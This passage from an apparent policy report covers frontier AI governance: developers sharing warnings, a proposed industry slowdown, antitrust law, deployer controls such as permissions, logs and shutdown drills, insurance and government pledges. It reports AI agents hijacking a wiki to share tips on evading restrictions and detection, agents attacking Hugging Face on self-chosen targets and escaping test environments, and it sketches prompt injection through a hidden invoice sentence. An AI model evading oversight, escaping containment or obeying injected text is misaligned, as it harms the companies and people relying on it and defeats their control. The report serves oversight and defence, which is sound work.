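The tester first has to persuade a manager that the problem affects other companies too. Alder may still withhold the warning to protect its secrets, because a useful description may reveal how it built the classifier. It could share the attack method without the classifier's design, which is usually enough for another company to run the same test.

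Alder's lawyers then read the draft. The method clearly fits the agreement's category of vulnerabilities, but the warning would also be a dated record that Alder knew of the weakness. If someone exploited it before Alder finished the repair, that record could help a victim's lawyers. According to the Forum's brief, companies will also share less if taking part could trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator. US aviation handles a similar fear by sending confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the regulator that punishes pilots.

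If the warning reaches Birch, its staff have to reproduce the attack, change their own safeguards and check that the change works. Rivalry matters most at this stage, because a stricter classifier will block some legitimate scientists, and Birch may hesitate to annoy them if it suspects that Alder has not tightened its own safeguards in the same way. The Forum has published no rule that obliges a member to act on a warning or to tell the sender what it did. A hospital that runs Birch's model is outside the channel, so it learns of the weakness only if Birch decides to tell it.

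Nolan reports that in 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, its agents had separately hijacked a German programming wiki. They made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips on evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI did not disclose this publicly until researchers found out. Other developers could have used a warning to search their own logs for the same behaviour. OpenAI may have warned the Forum's other members privately, but no published record shows that it did. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing of early signs like this one, which may not meet the legal definition of an incident.

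### Amodei's call to slow down

By summer 2026, some people inside the companies wanted to go well beyond sharing warnings. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, senior staff at several developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

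In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei turned this wish into a plan. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a devoted group on targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

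Amodei wants training to continue, but under the plan companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models show such behaviour, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

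| Step | What it asks for | Whom it bound in September | What followed by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives outsiders lasting, employee-like access | Anthropic, by its own promise | Evaluators started work at Anthropic; OpenAI announced a narrower pilot |
| Coordination among democracies | Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Nobody | Amodei outlined legislation that would include such limits |
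| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with shared interests such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Nobody | The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Only the second and third steps would directly slow any company down, and neither was binding. The first step matters because rivals will not trust one another to hold back unless someone can check that they are doing so.

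Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk responded on X that "Dario is right". Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. It had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. Demis Hassabis also agreed publicly that day. But none of the three announced a limit on how fast their company would improve its models, and Anthropic released a more capable model on 9 November. Amodei had said that progress under the plan would "still seem fast", so the release does not prove bad faith, but it shows how hard it would be for an outsider to tell whether any company had slowed down.

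Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic did not delay its sale of shares. He mainly objects to companies setting the pace at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. He argues that evaluators would either earn salaries funded by the industry's backers or earn far less than the company employees they work beside and eventually apply to join them.

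The objection about money is partly right. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team supports Karpf's worry that evaluators may go to work for the companies they evaluate. Karpf's broader argument is stronger, because a company can ask the evaluators it invited in to leave, and companies that set their own speed limit can raise it. Amodei calls on governments to make the first step compulsory, but Karpf replies that Anthropic favours rules it already meets. A useful test of any proposal is whether it would still restrain Anthropic if the company fell behind.

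### Sharing warnings and limiting output under US law

Companies that set limits together also risk breaking US competition law, known as antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, and companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

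An agreement to limit output is usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause would look like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. But warning a rival about a dangerous flaw does not limit output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns.

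| Arrangement | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Alder stops work on a model after a bad test, without consulting anyone | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Alder sends Birch a method of attack, for use only in safety work | Low |
| Alder and Birch agree on how to test models | Usually low, but higher if the method shuts out smaller rivals |
| Each hires the same auditor under a separate contract, and the auditor can order a pause | Substantial, because one company's failed test would hold back the other's product |
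| Alder and Birch promise each other to pause if either one's model fails a test | High; a court could find it illegal per se |

Some safety information is close to what competition law forbids competitors to share. If Alder tells Birch that its unreleased model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, Birch can prepare its defences, but it also learns roughly how advanced Alder's next product is. An industry body can reduce the legal risk by passing on the warning without naming the company or model or giving a release date.

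The last two rows of the table are versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on that model. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the problem. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, checks and penalties make such a pause more effective but also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. In the race example, a penalty above 1 would lead both Alder and Birch to pause, but a contract containing that penalty would be strong evidence for anyone suing them.

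A good motive would not necessarily protect them either. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful.

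Developers could cite a more helpful case from 1984, about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court repeated that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it weighed the benefits of these limits because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some restraints. It still struck the limits down. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider that it would take years of litigation to find out.

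### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei anticipated this problem in the September essay, where he wrote that the government should mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

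Officials reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that keep smaller ones out, and an exemption would then let the large companies agree on how hard to compete with each other. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

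Some senators supported an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported their attempt four days after Amodei's essay. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed structuring safety talks without one.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' responses as acceptance. It also cites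 the waiver request as a sign that the companies knew the law might forbid what they were doing.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers argue that the four companies took a "shortcut" by holding back together instead of each taking responsibility individually, and that customers got less for their money. The subscribers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, nor do they object to a company slowing down by itself.

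The case has obvious weaknesses. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required a complaint like this to include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and "Dario is right" is an opinion rather than a promise. The subscribers would also have to show that they received a worse product than they otherwise would have, even though the companies have kept releasing better ones. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may be the subscribers' most useful evidence, depending on what the companies discussed.

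Even a weak case can worry a company, because a successful plaintiff receives three times the loss. If a court found that 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for six months, their loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, though the panel may not represent the whole profession. Guidance makes sense for sharing information and testing, where companies mostly need to know what regulators will tolerate. Regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones.

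Guidance would do much less to protect a joint slowdown. A federal agency can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Protection from those suits generally has to come from Congress.

### What leaders can do without an exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can already do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. The simplest course is for each company to set and follow its own conditions for stopping. OpenAI did something like this in late September, when Fortune reported that it was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a closed test environment. A company takes less legal risk if it ties its pause to what its own model can do. Anthropic has promised to delay if its rivals take the same precautions, which a plaintiff could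 more easily describe as an invitation to agree.

Companies that share warnings should write down beforehand which subjects are off limits, especially prices, release dates and plans for buying computing power. A competition lawyer should attend the meetings and keep a record. Engineers who work on safeguards can usually represent their companies in these discussions, since they need the technical details and have less reason than sales executives to ask about a rival's release dates.

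Developers can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act for joint research. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a research venture, a court must judge it under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss rather than three times that amount. The Act could cover a shared laboratory trial or new methods for detecting deception, but not a promise to hold back products. Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned arrangement. In 2020 the department answered such requests within days so that medical suppliers could work together during the pandemic.

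Developers may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because a doctrine that the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s lets competitors jointly seek even rules that would limit competition. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers who are suing do not object to this either. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would also answer much of Karpf's objection, provided the developers did not write it.

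## What companies that use AI can do

A bank, hospital or manufacturer that trains no frontier models still decides which work to give an AI system, what that system can access and how quickly people could take the work back. It has no say in how fast developers move, and it is outside the channel they use to warn one another. Caution also benefits a company that deploys AI more than it benefits a developer in a race. A bank that checks its agents carefully spends more than a careless competitor, but it avoids losses that would fall largely on the bank itself.

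### Finding the systems and naming their owners

A company can start by listing every AI system and agent in use. Purchasing records show only what it knowingly bought. Staff also use chatbots through personal accounts, and suppliers add AI features to software the company already owns. So whoever compiles the list has to check expense claims, login records and software update notes, and ask staff what they use. Staff will answer more honestly if the company promises not to punish past use.

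Each entry should give the system's purpose, its supplier and model version, the data it reads, the accounts it holds and the actions it can take without a person. Most entries will be short. Agents deserve the most attention, and large companies are adopting them quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that, among companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22 per cent.

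Companies reviewing their AI agents should be prepared to drop some of them. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). They advise organisations to consider whether they could cut back or drop a low-value repetitive process, because this may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

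Every system that remains needs a named owner who answers for what it does. The head of claims is a better owner for a claims agent than the head of IT, because the owner has to judge how many wrong settlements the business can tolerate. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a name on the standing instructions that agents carry out, since an agent can keep following an instruction long after its author has left the role. A simple way to do this is to require employees to hand over their agents before they leave, as they do with their keys.

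### Limits, approvals and records

An agent should have its own account rather than borrow an employee's. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent or user, so that the company can trace an action to someone accountable. The account should give access only to what the agent's job requires. A claims agent needs to read claim files and propose payments, but not to change a customer's bank details. An agent that schedules factory maintenance can have access to read the sensors but not to change the machines' settings.

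Tight permissions matter partly because outsiders can turn an agent against the company that runs it. In a *prompt injection* attack, for example, a fraudster might hide a sentence in a repair invoice that tells the agent to approve the claim, and models sometimes obey such text. Filters catch some attempts, but if the agent's account cannot send money, an attack that gets past the filter cannot make it pay. Permissions also limit the damage if an agent goes somewhere nobody sent it, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Singapore's government suggests giving agents access only to an approved list of services, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

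Companies then have to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the six agencies want approval for high-impact actions, and Singapore's framework adds irreversible ones. Reversibility is often the more useful test. A bank can usually correct a wrong transfer between two of its own accounts, but a hospital cannot take back a dose it has given a patient. Spending limits also have to cover totals, because an agent that needs approval only for payments above $5,000 could make 400 payments of $4,900 and spend almost $2 million.

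Having a person approve an AI system's suggestions protects a company less than it seems to, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests. This is called *automation bias*, and it affects experts too. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

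A manager who receives 400 approval requests a day and gives each one a minute will spend nearly seven hours on them, and will soon stop reading them. It is better to ask for fewer approvals and to show the evidence before the agent's recommendation. The company can also include requests with known mistakes and count how many the approver catches. Singapore's framework for agentic AI calls for regular audits of whether human oversight still works, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

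Finally, the company needs a log of what each agent did. It should include the instruction, the data the agent read, the tools it used, the action it took, the model version and the name of anyone who approved the action. Recording the model version lets the company check whether a rise in errors followed an update. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and a few events, such as a failed attempt to open a forbidden system, should alert a person immediately.

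### Rehearsing a shutdown

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the power to stop an AI system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that power. A company that uses an AI agent can test its power to stop the agent at a quiet time. The agent's owner withdraws its credentials, and staff check that its scheduled jobs, its copies and any other agents it started have also stopped. They also look for half-finished work, such as claims the agent has approved but not paid, and record how long the whole process took.

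Working without the agent is the harder part. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 10,000 claims a month, or about 480 each working day. If a trained handler can settle 12 a day, the insurer would need 40 handlers to replace the agent. If it has kept only ten, they will settle 120 a day, and the backlog will grow by about 360 claims a day. The insurer might accept this for a week, arrange for contractors, or keep more staff. Its leaders should know how fast the backlog would grow before they cut the claims department. The remaining handlers should also settle some claims by hand every month, because skills fade. Many hospitals already practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail, and they can use the same drills to practise working without AI systems.

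An incident plan can follow the familiar steps in the Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *AI Incident Response* (2026): preparation, detection, containment, recovery and a review afterwards. But Robert Saul, an incident response team manager at Amazon Web Services, warned in an abstract for a workshop held by the US government standards agency NIST (2026) that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their plans for it.

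### What 200 clean checks can prove

Suppose the insurer's staff check a random 200 of the month's 10,000 settlements and find no errors. A faulty agent can pass this test by luck, so the head of claims can't conclude from it that the agent makes almost no errors.

If the agent gets a share *p* of claims wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 200 checks is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1 per cent, or 100 mistakes a month, that chance is about 13 per cent, so the checks would find no errors roughly one month in eight. The chance falls to 5 per cent when the error rate is about 1.5 per cent. If the checks find no errors, the insurer can therefore rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, but 1.5 per cent of 10,000 claims is still 150 wrong settlements a month.

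Statisticians use a shortcut for this called the *rule of three*. After *n* checks with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by *n*. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent, the insurer needs 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000 checks with no errors. The table assumes that each check takes 15 minutes and that a full-time employee works 150 hours a month.

| Checks a month, all clean | Highest plausible error rate | Claims that could still be wrong | Full-time staff needed |
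|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 | One third of a post |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | None, if reviewers never err | None, if reviewers never err | About 17 |

With five posts, the insurer can make a much stronger claim, but only if the checks find no errors. If staff find one error, they need about 4,700 checks rather than 3,000 to support the same claim.

Whether this is worth five salaries depends on how serious a mistake would be and how well people did the job before. If the insurer's own handlers used to get 2 per cent of claims wrong, 200 checks with no errors are good evidence that the agent is better. A hospital would probably want far more checks on an agent that reviews drug doses, since even one error in a thousand could kill someone.

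The insurer can make the checking more manageable by spreading it over time. At 200 clean checks a month, it reaches 3,000 after 15 months, as long as the agent and the mix of claims stay much the same. A new model version restarts the count. The insurer can also check every claim above a certain value and a random sample of the rest, though it should not use the claims chosen for their value to estimate the overall error rate.

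When a company checks its AI system's work matters as much as how many checks it makes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. A company that uses AI to settle claims and checks ten a day would find a fault affecting every claim on the first day. If it instead made 200 checks at the end of the month, it would find the fault after 10,000 bad settlements.

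The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers spot every error. If they catch only 80 per cent, then 200 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of almost 1.9 per cent. The insurer can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the sample, and it can test the people who approve payments in the same way.

### What to ask a supplier

A company that uses a supplier's AI model cannot see how the supplier trains or monitors it, so the contract has to require the supplier to disclose what the company cannot find out alone. The periods in the table are examples of what the company could negotiate.

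| Ask for | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Test results | Results for the version you will use, on work like yours, including the failures |
| Notice of changes | 60 days' warning before the model or its safeguards change, with the option to keep the old version while you test the new one |
| Incident reports | A warning within 72 hours of any incident that could affect you, even if it happened to another customer and nobody yet knows the cause |
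| Audit rights | Access to relevant records, or the full report of an outside auditor |
| Liability | A clear statement of who pays when the system fails in normal use, and a limit that bears some relation to the possible loss |
| A way to switch | Your data, instructions and logs in a form that another supplier can use, and help during the move |

Companies that use AI should put the most effort into getting notice of changes, because an unannounced update can invalidate months of checking. The notice should cover changes to safeguards as well as models. For example, when Anthropic loosened the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, a laboratory using the model would have found it answering requests it had previously refused.

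Leaders should not assume that the law or industry custom will fill a gap in the contract. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users still needs to be clarified. A hospital and its supplier can set out their own responsibilities in a page or two of their contract.

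Liability is usually the hardest term to win. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a hospital that spends $200,000 a year on a system and loses $5 million because of it would recover 4 per cent of the loss. The hospital may do better to accept the cap and use its bargaining power to get notice and incident reports, which can prevent the loss.

A small hospital is unlikely to be able to change a frontier developer's standard terms, but it can buy as a group with other hospitals or through a larger software company that has negotiated better terms. Banks in the European Union are in a stronger position because, since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for critical technology services to include audit rights and exit terms. Some companies run a model on their own computers so that they control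 the version and avoid unannounced changes, but they then have to secure it themselves.

A right to switch suppliers, like an off switch, can fail when needed if no one has tested it. The insurer could run a second supplier's system on a few hundred old claims each quarter and compare the results. It should also ask which model the second supplier uses, because products from different companies may depend on the same developer and fail at the same time.

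### Triggers that prompt a review

Stock exchanges stop trading when a rapid fall in share prices reaches a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges wrote this rule when everyone was calm, so nobody has to invent one in a panic. A company that uses AI can likewise decide now which events will require it to review what an agent may do.

| Trigger | What happens | Deadline |
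|---|---|---|
| The supplier reports that a new model has crossed one of its thresholds for cyberattacks | The head of security reviews every account that agents using the model would hold | Before the upgrade |
| An agent tries to reach a system that is not on its approved list | The owner suspends it and informs the head of security | Within the hour |
| Staff find two or more errors in the month's 200 checks | People approve every settlement until the owner has explained the errors | Next working day |
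| Another user of the same model has a serious incident | Staff search the company's own logs for similar behaviour | Two days |

The insurer can calculate how often a numerical trigger will catch a real problem and how often it will give a false alarm. Suppose staff check 200 of the agent's decisions each month. If its true error rate is 0.1 per cent, they will find two or more errors in less than 2 per cent of months. If the true rate is 1 per cent, they will find that many in about 60 per cent of months. A trigger of one error would catch the worse agent in 87 per cent of months, but it would also go off in 18 per cent of months when the agent was performing well. An insurer that can investigate quickly should prefer the one-error trigger, while one whose staff would soon learn to ignore it should choose two errors or pay for more checks.

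Capability triggers are harder to write because a bank cannot run a frontier developer's tests. It can borrow the developer's published thresholds, although developers sometimes change the wording, as Anthropic did with its biology threshold in May 2026. A bank can also keep a small set of tasks that its current agent fails, such as getting around a payment limit in a test copy of the bank's system. Staff would test every new version of the agent on these tasks, and the first success would mean that a control they had relied on no longer works.

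When a trigger goes off, somebody will want to waive it, particularly if the agent is saving money. The owner should therefore need the agreement of someone outside the department to waive it, and should record the reason.

### What the NIST and ISO standards require

Two documents can help a company organise all this. The first version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies against it. It divides the work into four functions:

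- *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and the list of systems.
- *Map* means describing what a system is for, where the company uses it and whom it could harm.
- *Measure* means testing the system and tracking how it performs.
- *Manage* means acting on the results, which includes having a way to switch the system off.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework for public comment. The draft is called the SI Risk Management Framework, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", but it keeps the same four functions. A company that starts with the 2023 version is therefore unlikely to waste its effort.

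ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires companies that follow it to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess both the risks of their AI systems and the systems' effects on people. A company must also compare its controls with the standard's list of 38 and justify any it leaves out. It must audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. A certification body can then inspect the company and issue a certificate, usually for three years with a shorter check each year.

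The certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing AI, not that any particular model or agent is safe. The insurer could be certified even if its agent made 150 mistakes a month, as long as the insurer had assessed and accepted that risk. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a supplier might hold one for a product that the buyer doesn't use. The company chooses and pays the certification body too, which gives that body the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

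A buyer can learn more by asking for the certificate's scope, the list of controls the supplier left out and the problems the last inspection found. For a deployer's own purposes, the standard is most useful as a checklist. A small manufacturer may get most of the benefit by following it without paying for a certificate.

### AI exclusions and dedicated insurance

Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered losses involving AI because the policies did not mention it. Lyons notes that lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers withdrew when hacking losses grew. Insurers are now withdrawing silent AI cover too. They have little history to base prices on, and one fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

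In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers and has no connection with ISO/IEC 42001, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | What it removes from general liability cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
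| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". This wording could apply broadly. For example, if an engineer used a chatbot to draft part of a design and the product later injured someone, the insurer and the manufacturer might disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. As of July, no court had issued a leading decision on such wording.

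The insurer Berkley has gone further, adding what it calls an absolute exclusion to policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, and even to a failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI. If a director faces a claim for poor oversight of an AI system, the policy might not pay for a defence.

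Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected most types of cover to include some version of them soon. But she thought some insurers might hold back because customers dislike exclusions, or might charge extra to cover the risk instead. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

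Existing insurance policies may still cover many losses from AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI failure halted deliveries, and that a directors' policy might respond if investors sued over exaggerated claims about AI. However, a policy that does not mention AI can lead to a dispute, as a think tank warned brokers in September (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Before the next renewal, a company could describe its two or three worst plausible AI failures to its broker and ask in writing which policy would pay for each.

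Dedicated AI insurance policies exist, but most companies have not bought one, according to an expert whom Hinton (2026) interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. One new provider, Harbor, plans to monitor a customer's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. This combination is attractive because an insurer that pays for failures has a good reason to watch for them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million in October. But 1,000 identical claims of $10,000 each would use up that amount, so a buyer should ask which larger insurer backs the policy.

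### What companies do, and whether it works

Much of the best recent evidence on company practice comes from a single survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) both draw on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations outside China. Respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment, so they probably know what their companies do, but they also have reason to think well of it. McKinsey also sells advice on the subject.

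| Share of organisations reporting | Previous survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| No policies on responsible AI | 24% | 11% |
| No business function mainly responsible for governing AI | 9% | 5% |
| At least one AI incident | 8% | 8% |
| An "excellent" response, among those that had incidents | 28% | 18% |
| Fewer incidents as an effect of their policies | 17% | 25% |

In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents considered inaccurate answers a relevant risk, and 71 per cent were actively mitigating it. For autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, the shares were 44 and 29 per cent. Companies thus seem much better prepared for a chatbot that gets a fact wrong than for an agent that does something nobody asked for. Only about a third had reached level three out of four for maturity in governing agents, at which all the necessary practices are in place.

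Some of these figures rest on few companies. Eight per cent of 500 is about 40, so the 18 per cent who called their response excellent were roughly seven organisations. The figures also depend on how an incident is defined. Stanford HAI used a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The definition covers harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of legal rights. It would not count a case where a colleague stopped an agent just before it caused harm.

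Sources outside the survey also suggest that AI-related problems are increasing. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review public reports of harm and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137 per cent over the same period. These increases don't show that AI became riskier to use, because companies were also using far more of it and journalists were paying it more attention.

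No published study appears to show that any of these practices reduces AI incidents. The closest evidence is that 25 per cent of respondents said their policies had done so, but they were judging what would have happened without those policies. Only 8 per cent of organisations reported an incident, so many of the respondents who credited their policies may have had no incidents to count. McKinsey also found that organisations with clear ownership of AI governance scored 2.6 out of 4 for maturity, against 1.8 for those without it. That score measures how many good practices a company has rather than how much harm it avoids, and a well-run company is likely to have both clear ownership and the other practices.

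By contrast, Hinton's interviewee, Erin Kenneally, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her company offers insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in the answer. A bigger problem is that a list of incidents leaves out every case in which a control prevented one, which can make effective controls look useless.

The case for these controls therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on experience with other technology. It is strong for some controls, such as limits on access, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot make payments from it. It is weaker for policies, committees and approvals, which depend on how people behave.

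A proper test would compare similar companies, or branches of one company, that adopted a control at different times, ideally in random order. If 8 per cent of companies normally had an incident each year and a control cut that to 4 per cent, researchers would need about 550 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Large insurers are among the few organisations with that many customers. They could offer a random half of those customers a discount for adopting the control, then compare the two groups' claims.

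## Pledges to governments and the laws behind them

Most people whom a frontier model might harm have no contract with its developer, so they can't write demands into one as a hospital can with its AI supplier. Since 2023, governments have tried to protect them partly by asking developers for pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that have signed all four main pledges.

### Four pledges compared

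In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more joined over the following year. In a September 2023 fact sheet, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the administration described the commitments as steps companies could take while it worked on regulation. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The White House accord followed on 29 September 2026, and the Paris Call, organised by France, followed on 9 November.

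| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | 16 at first and later 20, from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | About ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect their weights, report their abilities and limits, and label AI-made content | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model whose risks the company cannot keep tolerable | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Disclose abilities and risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and be able to shut models down |
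| Deadlines | None | February 2025 for the framework | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added in December | None |
| Means of checking | Mostly the companies' own reports | Published frameworks that anyone can read | The auditor, who reports to the board committee | Outside evaluators and national authorities, with no set procedure |
| Penalty in the pledge | None | None | None | None |

The strongest promise is in the Seoul commitments, which require a company to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable. If it cannot keep a model's risk below that level, it must not develop or release the model. The later 2026 accord has no such rule, so a company could confirm that all its controls work and still release a model that others would consider far too dangerous.

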